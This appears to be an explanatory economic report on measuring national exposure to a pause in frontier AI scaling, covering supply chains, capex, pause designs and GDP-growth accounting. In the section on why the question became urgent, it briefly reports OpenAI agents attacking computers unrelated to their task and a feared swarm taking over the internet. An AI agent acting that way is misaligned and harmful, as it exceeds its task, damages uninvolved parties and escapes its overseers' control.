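# Measuring national economic exposure to continued frontier AI scaling

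## What national exposure to AI scaling means

A country's economic exposure to AI scaling is the income or wealth it would lose if developers stopped training ever more capable AI models. Countries that build no leading models can still be highly exposed. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, and Norway's state savings fund owns shares in the companies that buy them.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Developers improve each generation partly by using more computing power, and continued scaling means this process and the investment that pays for the computing.

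Training is the computation that builds a model, and inference is the computation that runs it for users. The same data centre can do both, but halting training would not stop inference. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. Some of the income from AI would therefore continue. Inference already brings in well over half of AI revenue at Amazon's cloud business, according to remarks by Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy in Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026).

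A pause is an agreed or imposed halt or limit on training more capable frontier models. Versions of a pause differ widely in what they would stop, so an exposure estimate means little until the analyst specifies one. The analyst also has to describe the counterfactual, the world without continued scaling. For example, a chip factory that lost its AI orders might replace some of them with orders for phone chips, and only the shortfall would count as a loss.

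Economic exposure counts only what a country would lose from a pause in scaling. Its net stake is that exposure minus what it would gain from the pause, such as avoided harm. Suppose a pause would cost a country 2 per cent of GDP but spare it expected cyberattack damage worth 3 per cent. Its exposure is 2 per cent and its net stake is minus 1 per cent, so on these numbers it should welcome the pause. Trade and stock-market data can help estimate the 2 per cent loss, but they contain almost no information about the 3 per cent gain.

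### The supply chain and its geography

Money in the AI industry moves from users back through the supply chain. Customers pay a model developer, which rents computing from a cloud company or builds its own. The cloud company buys servers, server assemblers buy chips and memory, and chip manufacturers buy specialised machines. A cut in training would reduce spending along the same chain. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) map most of it for the Bank of Italy in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. The table follows their account and adds some company home countries and a few well-known suppliers.

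| Stage | Leading companies | Main countries |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI; DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Z.AI; Mistral | United States, China, France |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave; Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Baidu | United States, China |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom | United States |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea, some plants in the United States |
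| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Manufacturing equipment | ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Netherlands, United States, Japan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn, Inventec; Dell, HPE, Supermicro | Taiwanese and US companies, with plants in Asia, Mexico and the United States |
| Finance | Shareholders, bond buyers, banks, state funds | US capital markets, investors worldwide |

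A few high-margin companies dominate the main hardware stages, and the cost of entry keeps rivals out. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, this is clearest in chip manufacturing, where a leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars and requires know-how that others struggle to copy. When one of these companies is based in a small economy, its orders alone can noticeably affect the national accounts.

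Server assembly is the hardest stage to trace because a finished rack contains thousands of parts. It also involves countries that are rarely mentioned in discussions of AI. US server imports in the first nine months of 2025 came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

Cloud computing is more concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding about 65 per cent of the world market. Most estimates place roughly half of global data-centre capacity in the United States and a substantial share of the rest in China.

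Finance used to be a minor part of the chain because the big technology companies paid for their buildings out of their own cash. But *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) all spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in, though Microsoft did not. Meta plans to raise a record $97.5 billion (The Korea Times, *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout in October as AI spending fears deepen*, 2026), and Meta, Amazon and Alphabet have sold hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds over four years. The people and funds that bought those bonds, in whatever country, now carry some of the risk.

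Companies in the chain also own stakes in one another. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $190 billion at the end of June 2026, and Anthropic has committed to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon in the coming years. Both figures come from Globes' *דוחות אמזון מאכזבים; המניה נופלת במסחר המאוחר* (2026), a report on Amazon's results. If scaling stopped, Amazon could lose money on its stake and revenue from Anthropic. Amazon's market value already reflects both, so adding the Anthropic stake to it would count the stake twice.

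### The size of the boom

Capital spending, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which here are mainly data centres, chips, servers and power supply. For 2026, Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, a total of up to $740 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's tally of company announcements at the end of October. The technology site Tom's Hardware put the four companies' 2025 capex at about $410 billion, so the planned increase is up to 80 per cent.

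The 2025 total fits the companies' own forecasts. Alphabet expected to spend $91–93 billion and Meta $70–72 billion, according to CNA's *Mixed share reaction to megacap earnings burst, Meta droops* (2025). Finance News Network's *Amazon shares jump 12% as cloud and AI spending fuel record results* (2025) gives Amazon's forecast as $125 billion. Subtracting these three from the total leaves roughly $120 billion for Microsoft.

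Most of the spending plans for 2026 have risen since the spring. In April the highest estimate for the four companies was $725 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans, although Microsoft cut its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion in October. Jassy expects Amazon to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Totals that cover more companies are higher. Including SpaceX's plans would add up to $88 billion, J.P. Morgan expects $900 billion of AI capital spending worldwide in 2026, and Morgan Stanley forecasts more than $1 trillion for 2027.

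None of these totals is a national figure, and converting them takes care because they include spending on things other than AI and on buildings outside the United States. Amazon said only that the "vast majority" of its 2025 budget would go to AI. When Microsoft announced about $80 billion of data-centre investment for its 2025 financial year, it promised that more than half would be in the United States, so almost half could be spent elsewhere.

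Accounting choices also affect these figures. Meta's total includes repayments on certain long leases. Hindustan Times' *The new maths* (2026) reports that Microsoft has lengthened the assumed life of its data-centre buildings from 15 to 25 years and that, according to its finance chief Amy Hood, more future leases will therefore fall outside capital spending. A lower Microsoft figure may thus reflect the accounting change rather than fewer data centres. Sources also differ on which twelve months Microsoft's $170 billion covers. Quiroz-Gutierrez treats it as spending for 2026, while Asianet Newsable lists it as a target for the company's financial year, which ends in June.

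### Why the question became urgent

Calls to stop frontier training go back at least to 2023, when Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed a letter asking developers to pause for six months. Most heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They cited the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone as a reason nobody had done so already.

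On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the phrase. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for a change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay set out three steps:

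1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

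China is the main obstacle to the third step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and might later seek a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. In the meantime, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The most ambitious agreement would be a full pause, which he considers unlikely because each side would struggle to verify that the other had paused.

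Amodei's rivals answered within two days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and also promised to admit independent evaluators. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saw the "right path forward" in the essay. President Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax. On 21 September Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, moving the matter from company executives to foreign ministries.

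People who agree on pacing AI development can still disagree about pausing it. Amodei wrote in September that pacing did not mean halting model training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while proposing a law with speed limits on self-improvement. A day later, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The two proposals could have very different economic costs. Companies might keep building data centres at much the same rate under Amodei's proposal, using them for safety work and inference, whereas Lifland's would put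 many of the orders placed for 2027 in doubt.

Governments would have to bargain over any limit on computing power, and much of the cost would fall on countries outside the negotiations. A deal between Washington and Beijing could sharply reduce orders for companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The deal would also need those countries' cooperation, since a limit is easier to enforce with help from the places that make the chips and the chipmaking machines. A government that expects a heavy loss can refuse to take part, ask for compensation, or sign and then enforce the rules loosely. Negotiators who know the size of the loss can at least judge what compensation would be reasonable. They can also ask whether a government that objects on principle has a financial stake in the outcome.

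### Four indicators and two kinds of exposure

No single statistic measures exposure. Four indicators, each built mostly from published data, cover a good part of it:

- AI investment's share of GDP growth is the part of a country's growth that comes from spending on data centres, servers and related assets, after subtracting imports.
- Chip and server exports show how much a country earns by selling AI hardware, and the machines that make it, to the rest of the world.
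- Stock-market concentration is the share of a national stock market's total value that sits in a few AI-dependent companies.
- Sovereign fund holdings are the AI-dependent assets that a state owns through its investment funds, set against the size of its economy.

A distinction between location and ownership underlies all four. A country is exposed through location when the activity happens inside its borders, in its data centres, chip plants or assembly halls, and through ownership when its citizens or government hold AI-dependent assets abroad.

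Much of the spending on a data centre can add to other countries' GDP rather than the host's. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack with 72 of Nvidia's AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, of which roughly two-thirds, or $3 million, pays for the rack itself. If the rack goes into a data centre in Virginia, much of the other $1.5 million is spent on construction, power and cooling at the site, and supports American output. Most of the $3 million may go abroad, to chip plants in Taiwan, memory plants in South Korea and an assembler in Mexico, though Nvidia keeps a share for the design. US statisticians count the imported rack as investment and then subtract it as an import, so it adds nothing to US GDP on balance. The value added in making it counts towards the exporting countries' GDP.

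If the same rack were in Ireland, the site work and the running of the data centre would count towards Irish output, but the profit from renting out the computing would ultimately belong to the shareholders of an American cloud company. If Norway's state fund were one of those shareholders, Norway would have a stake in the rack even if it had supplied none of its parts.

The growth and export indicators measure location, and sovereign fund holdings measure ownership. Stock-market concentration fits neither category neatly, because it is based on where companies list their shares, regardless of who owns them. TSMC dominates the Taiwanese market, yet foreign investors hold most of its shares and would bear most of the loss if the price fell. Location can also be hard to determine. Carpinelli and colleagues could not establish how the geography of data centres translates into reported profits,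 because multinational companies set the prices for trade between their own subsidiaries.

The two kinds of exposure are also measured in different units, so they cannot simply be added together. Lost exports are lost income, and the loss repeats every year until the factory finds other customers. A fall in the value of a fund is a loss of wealth, which happens once and may reverse. None of the four indicators includes the foreign shares that households own directly or through their pensions, which may be the largest stake held by a rich country with no sovereign fund.

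## Deciding what a pause would stop

The four indicators measure exposure only once the analyst has chosen which kind of pause to assume. A ban on the largest training runs would leave most of the world's AI computers in use, while a freeze on total computing power would end most purchases of new ones.

### Three versions of a pause

A halt to the largest training runs would forbid any run above a set size, measured in arithmetic operations. It would not limit inference or smaller experiments. The pause on AI research and development that Lifland calls for would stop those experiments too.

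A cap on total computing power would limit how much companies or countries could operate, whatever they used it for. Developers could still train new models, but only with capacity that could otherwise serve users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, the world would reach a cap set at twice the present stock within eight months.

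Chipmakers would suffer more from a cap than the companies that run the chips. When the stock of computing power triples in a year, that year's chip sales equal twice the stock at the start of the year. If a cap froze the stock, customers would buy only replacements, or about a fifth of the stock each year if chips last five years. Sales, measured in computing power, would fall by roughly 90 per cent.

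A halt to data-centre construction would stop new buildings but leave existing ones running. It would not directly prevent any training run, and operators could still swap old chips for faster ones. Builders and suppliers of cooling and power equipment would lose most of their AI orders, while chipmakers would lose somewhat fewer. The effects would depend heavily on whether the rule let companies finish half-built sites.

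Amodei's September proposal to pace development is milder than all three.

### How AI computing divides between training and inference

To estimate the cost of halting training runs, an analyst needs to know how much computing they use. Companies rarely publish this. The best figures come from leaks to journalists and, since January 2026, from the filings AI companies make before going public.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and $1.8 billion on computing for inference. Journalists saw the underlying numbers in documents that OpenAI had shared with investors that September, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. OpenAI had spread the cost of research computing over "multiple years", which Epoch assumed meant two. Assuming three would add $1 billion to the R&D estimate. The inference figure presumably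 excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

Anthropic's 2025 figures, which Epoch AI took from reports in The Information, are $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference. The inference figure is derived from the company's reported profit margin. Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus US regulators require before a share sale, provided firmer evidence in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates the split for the first half of 2026.

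| Company and period | R&D | Inference for users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion (74%) | $1.8 billion (26%) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion (60%) | $2.7 billion (40%) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion (66%) | $2.4 billion for paying customers (27%) and at most $0.6 billion for free users (7%) |

The share of OpenAI's computing spending that goes to R&D may have fallen since 2024. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D computing in 2025, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a reported total of $16.3 billion for cloud computing that year. These figures imply an R&D share of about 55 per cent, though the projection and the later total may not be comparable.

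These shares describe frontier developers, while Amazon also rents computers to many customers who never train a frontier model. That explains why the shares look so different from Amazon's cloud AI revenue, well over half of which Amazon says comes from inference.

Only a small part of R&D compute spending goes into the training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax. Most of the rest pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. At Anthropic, R&D also includes staff use of Claude, which is inference and could continue under a training halt.

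Denain and Wu estimate the cost of most runs from the number of operations:

Cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25 per cent of peak, and costs $22 million at $2 an hour. Both assumptions are uncertain. Denain and Wu vary the share of peak mainly between 15 and 35 per cent and the price between $1.50 and $3, and across those ranges the highest cost is more than four times the lowest. The MiniMax result also relies on one family of video models. Excluding that family lowers the estimate to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent.

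OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch's study of frontier labs. The rest runs things like advertising systems, smaller developers' models and image generators. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable because the company disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. Epoch converted that into the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gave 1.64 million. For Google and Meta, Epoch had to guess how much of each parent company's computing goes to frontier work, and it calls the overall result tentative.

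If the five developers use 45 per cent of the world's AI computing and devote 60 per cent of their share to R&D, frontier R&D takes about 27 per cent of the world total. If final training runs use a tenth of that, they take about 3 per cent. A ban on all frontier R&D could therefore idle about ten times as much computing as a ban on large runs alone. The estimates of 27 and 3 per cent are rough because they apply ratios from a few companies to others that publish no comparable data.

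Frontier developers' share of new orders is probably higher than their share of existing computers, because they have been growing faster than the rest of the market. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If all five developers had grown at OpenAI's rate from a 45 per cent share, they would have taken about two-thirds of the capacity added over the next year, and their R&D alone would have taken about 40 per cent. A chip exporter depends on new orders, so 40 per cent may be a better guide to its exposure than 27 per cent.

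### Converting activity into a loss

A simple formula turns these shares into a national loss:

Loss as a share of GDP = A × F × R

- A is AI-dependent activity as a share of GDP, counting only value added inside the country.
- F is the part of that activity tied to frontier training. For a cap or a construction halt, F has to include everything the rule stops, even if it would have served inference.
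- R is the part of the affected activity that the country loses and does not redirect to other uses.

Growth and export data help to estimate A but contain almost no information about F or R, so two analysts who agree on every trade statistic can still produce estimates of the loss that differ tenfold.

In an invented country with a GDP of $500 billion, AI-dependent activity makes up 6 per cent of GDP. Making chips and servers for new capacity accounts for 5 percentage points, and running existing data centres accounts for 1. Every number in the table is an assumption.

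| | Halt to largest training runs | Cap at today's computing power | Halt to data-centre construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: AI-dependent activity | 6% of GDP | 6% of GDP | 6% of GDP |
| F: part the rule affects | 25% | 83% | 83% |
| R: part lost and not redirected | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Loss in the first year | 0.6% of GDP | 4.0% of GDP | 3.0% of GDP |
| Loss in money | $3 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion |

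For the training halt, F is close to the 27 per cent global estimate for frontier R&D, assuming that experiments wind down along with the large runs they prepare for. For the cap and the construction halt, F is the five-sixths of activity that supplies new capacity. R is 80 per cent under the cap because factories keep some replacement orders and find a few other customers. R is lower under the construction halt because operators can still refit old buildings.

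The choice of version matters most, since it moves the loss from 0.6 to 4.0 per cent of GDP. Within the training halt, changing one input at a time gives these results:

- Moving A between 5 and 7 per cent changes the loss only from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent.
- Moving F from 3 per cent (final runs only) to 40 per cent (R&D's possible share of new orders) changes it from 0.07 to about 1 per cent.
- Moving R from 10 to 90 per cent changes it from 0.15 to 1.35 per cent.

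Of the inputs, R therefore changes the answer by the most percentage points and has the least evidence behind it. A is the easiest to measure and changes the answer the least.

### How duration enters

The formula gives the loss for one year. For a longer pause, the analyst calculates each year separately and adds the results, because A and R change over time.

R should fall as factories find other customers. Suppose that under the training halt it drops from 40 per cent to 20 and then 10. If A stays at 6 per cent, the three-year loss is about 1.05 per cent of one year's GDP. But A might have grown without the pause. If it had risen by half each year, the loss would be about 1.4 per cent.

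Under a cap, that missing growth eventually accounts for most of the loss. If the country's work on new capacity would have grown from 5 per cent of GDP to 7.5 and then 11.25, but the cap holds it at 1 per cent, the annual loss rises from 4 per cent of GDP to 6.5 and then about 10. The missing growth is activity that does not yet exist and might never have appeared. Epoch warns that rapid growth in AI capital spending may not continue after 2026, so an analyst who extends the boom for many years could overstate the cost of a cap.

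Contracts can delay the damage from a pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about half of the total before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Its arrangement with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, is easier to leave because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill for the quarter.

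Under firm contracts, the developer bears the first loss from a pause, rather than its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments remain. A country that makes the chips might therefore lose little in the first year, while investors elsewhere lose a great deal. The contracts protect suppliers only as long as the developer can pay, and a government ban might release the developer from some of them.

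A pause's effect depends on how long companies expect it to last as well as on its legal length. If cloud companies expect governments to renew a six-month halt, they may cancel orders as though it were permanent.

### The dispute over redirection

People who expect hardware demand to survive a training halt point to the shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic manages its chips as one pool and says in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so it could use idle training chips to serve paying customers. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

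Chip suppliers made the same case after Amodei's September essay. 박 (2026), in *AI CEO들 "속도조절" 외치는데…반도체 현장은 "물량 더 달라"*, found that memory customers were asking for more chips and saw no sign of cancelled orders. The US memory maker Micron had secured about $100 billion of minimum revenue in contracts running to 2030. In *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026), chip-industry sources said they expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising. These sources have an interest in saying so, and they were reacting to a proposal that would not have halted training.

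The opposing argument is that companies are buying hardware now to earn money from future models. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once delivered. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year, so it needs rapid growth to pay for the deals, and it may need better models to get that growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails. A halt that bound every developer would remove the fear of rivals, but Anthropic would still need the revenue. In The Business Times' *AI slowdown calls from Anthropic, OpenAI may weigh on chip stocks*, Charu Chanana of Saxo Markets said technology share prices were based on the assumption that model development would continue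 at a relentless pace, though she expected work already under way to protect suppliers of memory, cooling and power equipment.

The two camps are partly addressing different questions, because reusing a computer is different from ordering a new one. If Anthropic switched all its R&D computing to paying customers, its capacity to serve them would rise about 3.5-fold. Customers would fill the extra capacity in roughly ten months if demand grew as fast as revenue did in the third quarter, when it rose 47 per cent. It would take closer to eighteen months if demand grew at the pace of spending on serving customers, which rose about 2.3-fold in a year. During that time the data centres would stay busy but Anthropic would have much less reason to buy chips, so redirection would protect Virginia's data centres well before it protected Taiwan's chip factories.

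A ban on final training runs alone would have a much smaller effect. If those runs take a tenth of Anthropic's R&D computing, banning them would free enough to raise its serving capacity by about a quarter. Customers could use up that increase in two or three months. On current evidence, the optimists are probably right about a short, narrow training halt. Their argument fails for a cap on the world's chips at today's level, because the total could not grow however much users demanded. It holds only weakly under a construction halt, because new chips would have to fit into existing buildings.

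In the one real case, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), while its revenue and computing costs continued to grow. The delay fits the optimists' view, but it affected only one model at one company, and investors had no reason to think scaling was over.

### Short-run losses and forgone productivity

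Share prices would react first. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported that chip shares fell on 14 September after a mere call for slower development, though oil and interest-rate worries also weighed on markets that day. Orders would fall next, as contracts allowed, and suppliers would then cut overtime, hiring and jobs. Firms that depend most on AI servers would be affected soonest. IBTimes Australia's *SK Hynix ADRs Fall More Than 6% as Memory Rally Breaks* singles out SK Hynix among Korean companies because the high-bandwidth memory used beside AI chips is central to its premium sales.

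As with Amazon's stake in Anthropic, an analyst who adds a chipmaker's lost future profits to the fall in its share price would count the same loss twice, because the fall already includes those profits.

The long-run loss is the extra output that better models would have made possible across the economy. Existing models would continue to spread during a training halt, so the loss includes only what better models would have added beyond them. The four indicators do not capture this loss. A farming country with no chip plants, data centres or AI shares would score zero on all four but could still lose a good deal of growth.

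Suppose future models would have added 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in every country. A two-year pause would then leave output about 0.4 per cent below its former path. If the gap lasted ten years, the total loss would be about 4 per cent of one year's GDP, nearly three times the 1.4 per cent that the invented chip exporter loses over three years of a training halt. The 0.2 points are pure assumption, and developers might close part of the gap by moving faster once the pause ended.

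The ranking of the three versions by economic damage may reverse in the long run. A training halt reduces hardware orders the least but directly prevents better models. A cap reduces orders the most, but companies can still research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing, as Epoch notes. A chip exporter might therefore prefer the training halt, while a country that only uses AI might prefer the cap.

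## AI investment's share of GDP growth

Analysts often measure a country's dependence on AI by the share of its economic growth that comes from AI investment. For the United States in 2025, published figures run from "basically zero" to 92 per cent. Most of that gap comes from choices about which spending to include, whether to subtract imports and which months to cover.

### The calculation

The national accounts break GDP growth down by type of spending. Each type's contribution to growth is the number of percentage points it adds to the growth rate. Calculating AI's share takes four steps:

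1. Choose the lines of the national accounts that contain AI investment.
2. Work out each line's contribution to growth.
3. Subtract the contribution of net imports of the same goods.
4. Divide the result by total GDP growth.

Three economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, set out a method for the first three steps that anyone can repeat with public data. They include four lines:

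- Computers and peripheral equipment includes the servers in data centres, along with ordinary office computers.
- Software includes all business software, whether or not it has anything to do with AI.
- Data-centre construction includes the buildings but not the machines inside, which cost far more.
- Power facilities includes electrical work for data centres and for everyone else.

They leave out communication equipment, which mixes data-centre networking with mobile phones and broadcasting gear.

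The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, publishes many contributions to GDP growth in an "expanded detail" table, listed in its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). That table is safer to use than press reports, which can attach the same figure to different categories. For the third quarter of 2026, Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) gives a 37.4 per cent rise for information processing equipment, while Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) gives the same figure for computers and related equipment. Information processing equipment is the wider category and includes medical instruments and photocopiers.

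For a line that has no ready-made figure, Soto and colleagues use this formula:

C = (N₀ ÷ Y₀) × 4g + (N₁ ÷ Y₁) × (G − 4q)

- C is the line's contribution in percentage points, at an annual rate.
- N is spending on the line and Y is GDP, both in current prices. The subscript 0 marks the previous quarter and 1 the current one.
- g is the line's growth over the quarter after inflation, in per cent.
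- q is GDP growth over the quarter after inflation, and G is the same growth compounded to an annual rate.

The first term accounts for nearly all of a line's contribution to GDP growth. A line worth 1 per cent of GDP that grows by 8 per cent in a quarter contributes 0.01 × 4 × 8 = 0.32 percentage points. The 4 is there because the United States reports quarterly growth at an annual rate. The second term corrects for compounding, and an analyst can usually skip it. Even with GDP growing at 4.3 per cent, it adds only about 0.003 percentage points for a line worth 5 per cent of GDP.

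### Why imports come off

The investment lines record what companies buy, including imports such as the rack in the Virginia example. An analyst who does not subtract imports counts the output of Taiwanese chip factories and Mexican assembly plants as US output.

Soto and colleagues subtract net imports of computers, peripherals and parts. Some imported computers are laptops for households, which never entered the investment lines, so subtracting all of them would remove too much. The Fed economists therefore multiply the trade shares by a weight, calculated separately for imports and exports:

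w = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

If capital goods made up 60 per cent of the two categories, the method would subtract 60 per cent of computer imports. This weight assumes that computers are split between firms and households in the same proportion as traded goods in general. Server imports have grown so quickly that the business share of computers is probably higher, in which case the method subtracts too little.

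The total also still includes some foreign equipment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* cites research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed showing that AI-related products made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025. About half of these were computer hardware, and the rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. An imported transformer or cooling unit can therefore count as American output within the power or construction line.

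### The first quarter of 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. AI investment contributed a net 0.73 percentage points, according to the Fed economists' estimates reported by Axios. The contribution was 1.18 points before subtracting 0.45 points for imports.

| | Percentage points | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment before subtracting imports | 1.18 | 56% |
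| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.45 | −21% |
| AI investment after subtracting imports | 0.73 | 35% |

The import adjustment turns "more than half of growth" into "about a third".

Statistical agencies revise GDP several times, and economists call each version a data vintage. For the same quarter, the Econbrowser blog post *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* puts the Fed economists' net estimate at 0.63 points of 1.6 per cent growth, or 39 per cent. AI's contribution is smaller in this vintage, but its share is larger because total growth is lower by a greater proportion. AI's contribution and total growth have to come from the same vintage, since dividing the other vintage's 0.73 points by 1.6 would wrongly give 46 per cent.

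### Why published estimates disagree

| Estimate | Period | Spending included | Imports subtracted | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soto and colleagues | 2026 Q1 | Computers, software, data centres, power | Computers and parts, scaled down | 35% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | 2025 Q1–Q3 | All information processing equipment, software | Technology imports | About 20% |
| Knightley, broad | Year to 2026 Q2 | All information processing equipment, software, data centres | None | 50% |
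| Knightley, core | Year to 2026 Q2 | Computers, software | None | 44% |
| Knightley, preferred | Year to 2026 Q2 | Computers, software, data centres | Computers, parts and chips | 36% |
| Carson Group | 2025 | IT equipment, software | None mentioned | 36% |

James Knightley's three figures come from the Dutch bank ING. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026) rounds the preferred one down to "around a third" because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. The last row comes from *AI Showed Up In A Big Way In 2025 GDP Data*, by the investment firm Carson Group. Three of the estimates are 35 or 36 per cent, but the agreement is partly luck, because Carson Group's estimate does not subtract imports and the other two do.

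Counting more types of equipment can raise or lower AI investment's estimated share of GDP growth. Knightley's broad definition gives a higher share than the core one, but in 2025 the extra categories often lowered it. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy show that in the third quarter of that year, computers added 1.9 percentage points to private fixed investment growth and software added 0.4, while other information processing equipment subtracted 1.0. Leaving out that other equipment would have raised the combined contribution from 1.3 points to 2.3.

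Economists at the St. Louis Fed include R&D in their measure of AI-related investment, which the other estimates omit. Patro and Rubinton (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, conclude that this investment contributed significantly to US growth in the first nine months of 2025. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, lists their four categories as information processing equipment, software, data-centre construction and R&D. R&D matters for judging a pause, although the category also includes the development of drugs and cars, which is a good reason to leave it out. When OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model and books the cost as R&D, the national accounts treat the cost as investment in intellectual property, as Carpinelli and colleagues explain. An estimate without R&D therefore omits the spending that a training halt would stop first.

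Software has more influence on the net figure than its role in the AI boom would suggest. Soto and colleagues find that computers and software make the largest positive contributions, but imports offset much of the contribution from computers. Much of the remainder is software, a large share of which companies would buy even if no one trained another frontier model. Knightley assumes that AI accounts for most of the recent increase in software spending, but this can't be checked using the national accounts.

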